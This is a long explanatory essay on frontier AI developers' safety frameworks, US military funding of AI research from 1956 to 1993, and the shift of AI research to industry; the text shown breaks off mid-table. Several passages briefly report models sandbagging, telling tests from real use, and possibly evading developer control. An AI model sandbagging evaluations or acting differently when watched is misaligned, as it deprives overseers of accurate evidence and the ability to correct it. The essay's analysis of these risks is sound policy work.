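# Who builds advanced AI, what pressures shape it, and whether developers have credible safety plans

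## What a credible safety plan would contain

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and most have published policies for keeping those systems safe. Customers, investors and governments pay for the work and influence what the companies build, so a safety plan has to work in a business as well as in a laboratory. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority.

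### Developers, models and compute

A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. California's *SB 53* (2025) applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law places heavier duties on frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

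The model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set these weights through training rather than by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments requested at a 2023 summit, describes the process. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. They then add tools and filters and turn the model into a product.

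Compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models, accounts for much of the expense. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Few organisations can raise that much, and those that do must answer to their funders.

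Training by example also makes safety harder to establish. Engineers can read the instructions in a conventional program, but developers of a neural network often cannot trace why a given input leads to a given output. They therefore learn what a model can do mainly by testing it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, although each company has its own definition. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any person in nearly all fields. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and even a very capable system can be misaligned.

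### Misuse and loss of control

Safety plans address two dangers. One is misuse, in which a model helps a user do harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. The other is a model acting against its developers' intentions. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

California's legal definition of catastrophic risk covers both misuse and loss of control. The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of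 its developer or user.

Misuse and harmful behaviour by the model itself require different defences. To guard against misuse, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, vet customers, and secure the weights against thieves who would remove these protections. These measures do little about a model that itself behaves harmfully, so the developer also has to monitor what the model does before release. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and nuclear power to AI, but stresses that a model could escape control while still in training, whereas an aircraft's risks begin when it flies.

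Misalignment also makes the tests less reliable, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability when tested, which researchers call sandbagging.

### The parts of a safety framework

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025.

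Most of these policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Microsoft's policy, for example, has four levels for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the low level, the model offers nothing beyond public information. At medium, it gives some help to a specialist with a doctorate working on a known threat. At high, it gives meaningful help to that specialist with a novel threat, or to someone with an ordinary scientific education with a known one. At critical, it significantly lowers the barriers for a person with little skill. The twelve policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, in which AI speeds up AI development by doing expert-level research itself. Fewer cover models that deceive their developers.

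A credible plan pairs its thresholds with safeguards that protect the model's weights from theft and restrict what users can do with a released model. It also includes a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing models until those safeguards are ready. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Halting development is the more demanding commitment, because an unreleased model can still be stolen or misbehave inside the company. The plan's governance rules specify who runs the tests, who makes the decision and who checks it. All twelve policies have some provision for accountability.

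A worked case shows how the parts fit together. It builds on a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, and every number in it is invented. Suppose a developer will accept a chance of less than 1 percent a year that its model leads to a cyberattack causing over $500 million in damage. Its experts split the path to that harm into two steps. Criminals must steal the weights, and they must then carry out the attack. The yearly risk is the product of the two probabilities:

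P(harm) = P(theft) × P(successful attack, given theft)

The experts judge that once a model solves 60 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, thieves who obtained it would have a 10 percent chance of succeeding. To keep the risk below the limit of 1 percent a year, the chance of theft must stay below 10 percent a year (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01). Midway through training, the model scores 64 percent. The experts think the company's present security leaves a 30 percent chance of theft, which puts the risk at 3 percent a year. A stricter security standard would cut the chance of theft to 5 percent and the risk to 0.5 percent. The manager responsible stops the training run, engineers install the stricter standard, an outside auditor checks it, and training resumes.

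Here, any two of accepted risk, test score and safeguard strength determine the third. Campos and colleagues add that, in practice, developers have few safeguards against the gravest harms and can mainly vary how capable a model they build. The inputs are also much less certain than the arithmetic. A score of 55 percent might reflect a weak model or a test run with too little effort, and the 10 percent is expert opinion. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard keeps risk under a given limit.

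### Four questions for any plan

Risk management in older industries suggests four questions to ask a developer. How much risk does it accept? What evidence triggers each safeguard? Who can stop a project? Will it follow the plan even when rivals do not and revenue is at stake?

Aviation has a numerical limit on accepted risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Campos and colleagues argue that, in principle, regulators should also set such a limit for AI, through a democratic process. They found no AI developer that had explicitly set one for itself. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that safety frameworks still typically lacked the explicit numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear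 power.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows an international safety standard in defining risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. A capability threshold marks the point at which a developer must act, but does not specify how much risk may remain afterward. Without a stated limit, the developer accepts whatever risk remains after it applies the safeguards it chose.

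Numerical limits on AI risk have been proposed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to limit each company to a 1 percent existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) per month, with outside assessors enforcing the limit. A company that used its full allowance every month would run a risk of about 11 percent a year. Five such companies would together run a risk of about 45 percent a year, if their risks were independent. An explicit limit at least lets outsiders calculate the cumulative risk and object to it.

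Nuclear engineers decide in advance what evidence matters, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They draw event trees, which follow the possible consequences of an initial fault, and fault trees, which work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. They then estimate a probability for each path. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to do the same and to write the results as "if-then" pairs, such as "if a model reaches this score, then this safeguard must reach this strength." Both the score and the safeguard's strength have to be measurable. A standard such as "block 99 of these 100 attacks" is more useful than "make the model robust to attack" because others can see whether the company has met it.

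Existing policies define their thresholds in quite different terms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a procedure for converting them into numerical minimums that auditors could check, which suggests that the policies don't already contain such minimums. A trigger also works only if testing detects the relevant ability. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

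Who has the authority to stop a project depends on how the developer is organised. In the structure that Campos and colleagues borrow from other industries, a senior manager called the risk owner is responsible for a particular risk and decides how to handle it. A chief risk officer advises and challenges that manager but owns no risks, so the person giving the warning is not the one with the deadline. A board committee oversees both. Internal auditors report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. Staff also need to be able to report problems without retaliation, as they can in what aviation calls a just culture. Without that protection, each layer of management tends to pass good news upwards and hold back the bad.

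All of these people still work for the company or answer to its board. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and forbids materially false statements about their compliance, but it lets them choose the thresholds.

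Competition may be the hardest test of a safety plan. When a regulator sets a limit for all aircraft, no manufacturer gains an advantage by ignoring it. AI developers have much less of that protection. A company that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on third parties, who pay it nothing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a scenario in which a rival needs about a year to catch up with a leader that halts, so the leader would lose its place if it paused for longer.

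Some developers' safety policies consider a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what rivals' models already create. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives OpenAI's framework as an example. This approach is partly reasonable, since withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But the baseline rises as developers release more dangerous models. If each of ten successive releases is 10% more dangerous than the one before, every increase looks modest, but the danger ends at about 2.6 times its starting level.

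Campos and colleagues recommend that developers set their risk limits and thresholds, and put most security measures in place, before the final training run begins. Developers can roughly forecast which thresholds a planned model will cross, because performance tends to rise predictably with compute. Making these decisions early reduces the pressure from launch deadlines.

### Proof beforehand or correction along the way

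People can agree on the four questions and still disagree about whether any plan deserves trust. Some want developers to demonstrate a solution before they build very capable systems. Others think the best available plan is a process for finding and correcting errors as they appear.

While a model is weak, a developer can use tests to argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. Once the model is capable enough to do such harm, the developer instead needs positive evidence that it will not. Campos and colleagues call the means of producing this evidence assurance processes, and in early 2025 they knew of none that gave strong guarantees for large language models, the type of model behind today's chatbots. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that computer scientists still could not give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems would avoid specific harmful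 behaviours. Taken literally, a framework that requires a safeguard nobody has invented is a promise to stop development. Campos and colleagues agree that development must go on hold when safeguards fall short, but for assurance processes they ask in the meantime only for a credible plan to develop them, with its assumptions spelled out.

Defenders of correction reply that nobody can specify detailed safeguards for systems that do not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. One response is to keep frameworks open to revision. All twelve in METR's comparison provide for updates, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone since September 2023. Microsoft similarly defends its qualitative thresholds as giving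 it flexibility while understanding is still developing. The same flexibility allows a company to loosen a threshold that has become inconvenient. California's law places a small burden on doing so by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Much of the disagreement is about whether developers will be able to notice and reverse their errors. When users find a way around a filter, the company can often fix it within days and use what it learned to improve the next version. But a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. Loss of control is by definition an error with no clear way to recover, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would give little warning of it. Correcting problems along the way requires early failures that are small enough to survive and obvious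 enough to notice. Those who want safety demonstrated first doubt that systems more capable than their overseers will produce such failures.

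## Military funding of AI research in the United States, 1956 to 1993

From the early 1960s to the 1990s, the US Department of Defense paid for most of the country's AI research. It tried both open-ended grants and tightly specified contracts, so this history is useful for examining how far a funder's aims determine what researchers build.

### From a foundation grant to military money

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop on artificial intelligence. The foundation gave them $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999). Employers paid for industry researchers to attend, and the backing of IBM and AT&T's Bell Laboratories gave the academics credibility. Corporate interest soon cooled, and in about 1960 an internal IBM report argued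 against broad support for AI. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) says both companies pulled back because fundamental research might produce nothing marketable for more than a decade.

The US Air Force funded nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. The money came through the RAND Corporation, a think tank the Air Force had set up. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project in 1957 on a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they helped supervise his graduate students.

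### ARPA's open-ended grants

Funding grew much larger after 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) opened an office for computing research. Its first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, justified AI as a key to better command-and-control systems. He interpreted that purpose broadly enough to cover problem solving, language, pattern recognition and theorem proving. Project MAC at MIT mainly developed ways for many people to share one computer, but it spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Its yearly spending on AI was roughly a hundred times the Dartmouth grant.

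Most of the money went to MIT, Stanford, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, quotes Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon on how it felt to receive the money: "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with." Researchers told ARPA their plans only in general terms.

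The grants produced results well outside command and control. Project MAC's work on sharing computers shaped the commercial machines of the 1970s. ARPA's managers built the ARPANET so that their researchers could use one another's computers, and it led to the internet. According to Roland and Shiman, the armed services had not asked for the ARPANET.

ARPA let its researchers choose their own problems, but it gave this freedom to a small circle and influenced the field chiefly through its choice of researchers. Its computing office usually filled vacancies by inviting people from the community it funded. Licklider worked with an MIT colleague on the proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it without outside advice, and later returned to MIT to direct the project. Roland and Shiman report few complaints of favouritism, even from researchers outside the circle, but note that recruiting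 from within could keep rival views of the field from being heard.

### The turn to military relevance

In November 1969, amid public anger over the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. It barred the Defense Department from funding basic research that lacked "direct and apparent" usefulness to a specific military function. Congress repealed the provision a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. Lawrence Roberts, who then ran ARPA's computing office, recalled that the amendment brought more paperwork and a larger share of development work. It also led officials to emphasise AI's possible impact over its theory when they described the field to Congress.

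In the early 1970s the office put about 60 percent of its money into basic research and 40 percent into applied work. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, roughly reversed those shares. He wanted every proposal to state what was new about it, how to measure its success, and what interim tests it would face. AI researchers protested, and he later said they had wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". But the agency mainly asked for more in return for its money, and the National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much in these years.

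The Speech Understanding Research programme shows how such demands could go wrong. Roberts started it in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that could understand 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room, a few speakers and a restricted subject. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and expected to pay for another five.

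In 1976 the teams demonstrated their systems. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the test at the start, so researchers and officials disagreed about what HARPY had achieved. Some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency cancelled the second five years. Licklider's explanation was that the project had met its main objectives without producing "a conspicuously good demonstrable device".

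When DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance and ran them every year. Successful methods then spread quickly between laboratories and into products. Critics thought the shared tests also narrowed the range of methods researchers tried.

### The Lighthill report and the first AI winter

Researchers call a collapse of funding and confidence in their field an AI winter. The first was most severe in Britain. In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main public funder of British university science, asked James Lighthill to survey AI. Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, spent two months on the survey.

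The council published Lighthill's survey, with replies from researchers, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided the field by purpose. Some researchers wanted to automate particular tasks, such as reading handwriting, and others used computers to study the brain and nervous system. He credited both groups with respectable, though disappointing, progress. Work on robots and general problem solving was supposed to join the two areas into a single science, but he found little progress in that work and doubted that the single science existed.

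Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among 10 options at each of 10 steps faces 10 billion possible sequences, and two more steps multiply that number by 100. Faster computers help little against such growth. Lighthill argued that the programs that worked did so because people had built in detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. He gave the example of DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical data.

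Historians have questioned how independent Lighthill's survey was. Jon Agar, in *What is science for?*, argues that the council gave Lighthill preliminary guidance, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) also questions his independence. McCarthy observed in his review of the report that Lighthill named many researchers he had consulted but cited no specific papers.

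British academic confidence in AI stayed low for almost a decade. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, a £350 million collaboration between industry and universities. The University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) describes the programme as a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build a new class of computers.

The Lighthill report's influence in the United States is less certain. The Defense Department set up its own panel, which raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI. But Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said the report "didn't affect this country". American officials had been pressing for military relevance since 1969, so they may have needed little persuasion from Britain.

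### The Strategic Computing Initiative

By the early 1980s Robert Kahn, then head of DARPA's computing office, wanted to rebuild support for basic research. He believed that chips, computer design and AI were close to major advances. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, made Kahn's plan politically attractive by tying it to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about competition from Japan.

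DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the resulting plan, put the cost at about $600 million over five years, starting with $50 million in 1984 and rising to $150 million in 1986. By 1993 the agency had spent an extra $1 billion on the programme. The plan proposed three military applications:

| Application | Service | What it was meant to do | DARPA's estimate of what it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
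| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | Cross up to 50 km of country without a driver, at up to 60 km/h | 6,500 rules for navigation; 10 to 100 billion instructions a second for vision |
| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | Monitor the aircraft, track threats and talk with the pilot | Several thousand rules for basic flight systems alone, processed about 100 times faster than was then possible |
| Battle management | Navy | Forecast enemy moves, compare courses of action and draft orders | 20,000 rules; 10 billion instructions a second |

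The rules in the table belong to expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a list of if-then statements. Expert systems of the time averaged about 2,000 rules.

DARPA intended the applications to "pull" the underlying technology, as the land vehicle illustrates. A vehicle moving at 60 km/h has to recognise roads and obstacles almost instantly. DARPA extrapolated from laboratory experiments and estimated that this would take a computer 250 to 3,300 times the speed of the most powerful conventional ones. The computer also had to weigh no more than 500 pounds and draw less than a kilowatt. The army's vehicle therefore created a demand for vision software, which required computers with many processors working at once, which in turn required faster and more efficient chips.

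Politics had considerable influence on the choice of applications. One of DARPA's criteria was that they should involve all three services. Kahn had first proposed an underwater vehicle, which would have met few obstacles and needed only simple controls. But the navy already had secret programmes in underwater navigation, so he reluctantly accepted a land vehicle for the army, which left his successors with a much harder vision problem. Even so, the applications were due to receive only $27 million of the 1986 budget, compared with $83 million for the underlying technology.

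### What the programme delivered, and why DARPA cut it back

Speech researchers reached their goal of recognising 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker in moderate noise, and researchers working on written language beat their targets. Computer vision fell furthest short, and by 1987 planners had dropped the aim of reconnaissance in a changing environment. Even so, the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the vehicle with the next major advance in outdoor autonomous driving.

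Expert systems were the greater disappointment, because DARPA had expected them to supply the reasoning in all three applications. It hired two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build tools that any project could adapt. Teknowledge's tool arrived late and incomplete. IntelliCorp improved its existing product but never produced the general tool it had promised. The application teams had to rely largely on software written for each task. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never achieved the promised machine intelligence, despite some remarkable technical successes.

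The agency did get a military return on its wider AI spending. DART, a planning system, helped the US armed forces move troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1990–91. According to a report by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a former ARPA director said DART alone had justified the agency's entire investment in AI.

DARPA came under budget pressure in 1986. At about the same time, the market for Lisp machines (expensive computers built to run AI programs) collapsed because general-purpose workstations had overtaken them. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He had argued in print that AI had no unifying principles and that expert systems owed their success to clever programming for narrow cases. He gave each project leader fifteen minutes or less to justify their funding, and made clear that Teknowledge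 and IntelliCorp could expect no further support once their contracts ended. DARPA then reorganised its effort around high-performance computing for problems such as weather modelling.

The late 1980s are usually counted as the second AI winter, but government spending was slower to fall than the commercial market. The National Research Council reports that federal funding for AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. DARPA's spending on basic AI research, however, fell from $44 million to $36 million in 1988.

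### How far the funder decided what researchers built

Military aims influenced what researchers worked on. They explain the work on the land vehicle and the cockpit assistant, and the retreat from robotics in the 1970s. Between 1984 and 1988, applied work rose from 58 to 69 percent of federal AI funding. Funding for basic research also grew, from $44 million to $86 million, so the money for applied work did not simply come from cuts to basic research.

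DARPA had much less control over which methods worked. A detailed specification and a large budget failed to produce a general-purpose expert system. In DARPA's speech recognition programme in the 1970s, most teams tried to give computers knowledge of grammar and of the speaker. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, instead relied on statistics alone, such as the probability that one word would follow another, and their method was the one that lasted. DARPA ended the programme soon afterwards, but IBM kept the research going. The Bakers founded Dragon Systems in 1982, won DARPA contracts from 1986, and in 1997 released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

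Funders and researchers are also hard to separate. Kahn was a network engineer who had helped design the ARPANET, and Roland and Shiman describe Strategic Computing as his way of finding patronage for his own profession. Officials like him described researchers' ambitions in military terms at least as often as they turned military needs into research.

Neural networks are the best example of what this community left out. Most researchers in ARPA's circle wrote programs that followed explicit rules, and few tried to train networks on examples. Interest in networks revived in the 1980s and reached Strategic Computing late in the decade, but faded before the programme ended.

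Canadian funders were more patient. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which draws on public and private money, helped bring Geoffrey Hinton from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987. Hinton was also uneasy about how much American AI research depended on military funding. In 2004, when many AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, the institute started a programme under his direction. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Yann LeCun. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and companies soon dominated the field.

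The Canadian money was modest compared with DARPA's, and it only partly explains why the network won. The network also depended on chips developed for video games and on a huge collection of labelled photographs. But the money kept researchers working together on an idea that larger funders had mostly passed over. A small funder can sustain a line of research even when a dominant funder elsewhere delays it for years.

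### What safety meant to these funders

DARPA's planners thought of safety mainly as reliability in war. They wanted chips that could survive radiation and programs that could cope with an enemy's new tactics. They acknowledged that commanders worried about how autonomous systems would behave in the shift from peace to fighting, when the rules for using force might change quickly. They also expected that defence against nuclear missiles would have to depend almost completely on automated systems, because people could not make the decisions fast enough. In response, they sought to make the machines more adaptable and favoured expert systems, which could explain their reasoning.

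The navy tested its battle-management software at Pacific Fleet headquarters on the same data commanders received, but isolated the test system so that it could not accidentally affect real operations.

DARPA divided the programme's budget into military applications, the technology base, infrastructure and programme support. The budget had no heading for safety or for research on controlling intelligent machines. Organisations devoted to such research appeared only in the 2000s, and they depended on private donors.

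Funders had encountered the idea of superhuman machines. Lighthill received letters from respected scientists who thought that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he cited them as a reason to be sceptical of the field's promises. His scepticism was understandable in 1972, when robots struggled to tell everyday objects apart. In the same survey, he mentions that before British regulators certified an automatic landing system, which used conventional control engineering rather than AI, they demanded evidence that it would fail less than once in 10 million times. Nobody asked for such evidence about AI systems because they were still far from carrying passengers.

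The main public criticism of Strategic Computing on safety grounds came from outside the programme. Severo Ornstein, who had worked with Kahn on the ARPANET, helped to found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a membership group. He and two colleagues argued in 1984 that computers fail in situations their designers did not foresee, and that war consists largely of such situations. DARPA went ahead with the programme. When it stopped speech research in 1976 and general-purpose expert systems after 1987, it did so because its managers thought the systems could do too little.

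## How companies took over AI research from universities

In December 2012 Geoffrey Hinton auctioned DNNresearch, a company with three employees and no products. He had founded it that year with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, the two University of Toronto students with whom he had just won the image-recognition contest. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered $12 million for their work, according to Technology Times, and Hinton wondered whether he could get more. A Toronto lawyer told him he could hire a negotiator or hold an auction. Hinton chose the auction and ran it by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, where AI researchers had gathered for a conference. Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, treats that week as the start of the technology companies' contest over AI.

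Hinton's company drew bids from Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up that Google later bought. According to a 3M blog post, Hinton accepted $44 million from Google. Without adjusting for inflation, that is as much as the US government spent on basic AI research in 1984, and it comes to almost $15 million for each of the company's three employees. Google was mainly paying for those three people, because very few others then knew how to make large neural networks work.

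Google could also let Hinton run much larger models than a university could. Its research director, Peter Norvig, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to "run models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's". Other companies soon hired Hinton's peers. By 2015, Yann LeCun led AI research at Facebook and Andrew Ng led research at Baidu, according to The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport*. Both had belonged to Hinton's Canadian research programme.

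### Where the people, models and money went

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed and Neil Thompson of MIT and Muntasir Wahed of Virginia Tech measured the shift of AI research from universities to companies. They compared what companies and universities put into the research with the papers, large models and record test scores it produced. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the cost of the work was pricing academics out.

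Their hiring figures come from North American universities. In 2004, 21 percent of new AI doctorates went to industry, and by 2020 almost 70 percent did. Companies were also hiring AI professors at about eight times the 2006 rate. Industry's share of new doctorates has since fallen, from 77 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The share fell because universities went from hiring 79 new doctorates to 145, while company hiring barely changed, from 280 to 288. Industry still hires about twice as many new doctorates as universities do, and these counts don't show who gets the strongest candidates.

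Ahmed and colleagues looked at the ten largest AI models each year, using size as a rough measure of the computing power behind them. Industry's share of these models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. The researchers also followed 20 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Companies, alone or with a university partner, held the top score 62 percent of the time before 2017 and 91 percent of the time from 2020.

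The newest figures cover a slightly different group, the models on a hand-picked list of notable ones kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. Stanford HAI reports that companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while universities produced one on their own and five in partnership with companies. Universities produced this few even though a model can make the list by being influential or historically important as well as by being large, which ought to help them.

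Universities still write most AI papers, producing 68 percent of publications in 2024 against 11.5 percent for industry. *Who is leading in AI* (2023) cites a finding that papers with company authors drew about twice as many citations as others. But among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Secrecy may explain part of this drop, which is therefore weak evidence that research is moving back to universities. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how large their leading models are or how much data they trained them on.

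The gap in money is the widest, but also the easiest to exaggerate. According to Ahmed and colleagues, US agencies outside defence set aside $1.5 billion for AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone in 2019. Stanford HAI puts global corporate investment in AI at $582 billion in 2025, but $214 billion of that went to mergers and acquisitions, which pay a company's previous owners rather than its researchers. The rest includes investment in many firms that only apply AI.

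OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on compute in 2025. By comparison, the US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants over the twelve years from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

### Why the work needs so much outside money

Neural networks tend to improve as developers add compute and data, so staying at the frontier means paying for ever larger training runs. Training costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on a run one year must spend more than $1.2 billion two years later to keep up.

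Many developers keep their costs private, but estimated carbon emissions give a sense of how much AI training has grown. Training the network that won the 2012 contest released about 0.01 tons of carbon dioxide, by Stanford HAI's estimate. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, released about 72,800 tons. University budgets don't grow at that rate. On Canada's national research computing platform, academics' demand for the chips used in AI grew 25-fold in the decade after 2013, and the platform could meet only about a fifth of it.

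If a company's training costs grow more than threefold each year, it needs investors unless its sales grow as quickly. OpenAI began as a non-profit and changed its legal form to raise more capital. It raised $40 billion in one funding round in March 2025, and Anthropic raised $13 billion that September.

Much of the equipment belongs to larger technology companies, which rent it out. Early in 2026, Amazon told shareholders to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, and Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Capital spending is money for lasting assets, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them. These companies can pay for much of it from profits on advertising, shopping and cloud computing, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on.

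OpenAI's third quarter of 2026 shows what this does to a developer's accounts. The Next Web reported in November, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, that the company took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The costs behind that loss follow by addition:

costs = revenue + loss = $10 billion + $10.9 billion = $20.9 billion

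In the third quarter, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Over a full year at that pace, it would spend about $84 billion, earn $40 billion and need roughly $44 billion from investors. If those investors wanted a return of 10 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, OpenAI would have to earn about $88 billion a year, 2.2 times its third-quarter rate, to cover its costs and pay them $4.4 billion. That would not repay any of the money they invested.

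OpenAI would make a profit of about $9 billion a quarter if its revenue tripled again and its costs stayed the same, but its costs are rising. Its spending on compute rose from about $5.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and it has signed a five-year, $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle that starts in 2027, an average of $60 billion a year. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) that OpenAI's annualized revenue, its current rate of sales extended over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had barely changed in two months.

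A developer also can't easily stop training and rely on its existing models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, so rivals can soon match last year's best model at a fraction of the cost. A developer that wants to charge high prices has to keep offering better models.

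The figures for private companies are rough. Until a company lists its shares, outsiders mostly depend on its own statements and on leaks, and OpenAI has delayed its planned stock-market listing. Comparisons between OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue can also mislead because accounting methods differ. In September 2026 many outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, but Axios reported the next month that this figure included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

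The direction is clear enough, though, and it affects safety because a company that has committed to years of data-centre rent must pay it whether or not it releases its next model. That makes it even more expensive to hold a model back for more testing.

### Who is likely to build advanced AI

Any builder needs compute, money and skilled people. The table compares five candidates on the most recent figures available for each.

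| Possible builder | Compute | Money | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on it in 2025, and Anthropic $6.8 billion | $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 | Companies hire about 65% of new AI doctorates in the US and Canada |
| Chinese companies | Smaller training runs than US companies; Huawei makes a small but growing share of the world's AI chips | $12.4 billion of private investment in 2025, plus state funds | Researchers in China contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 |
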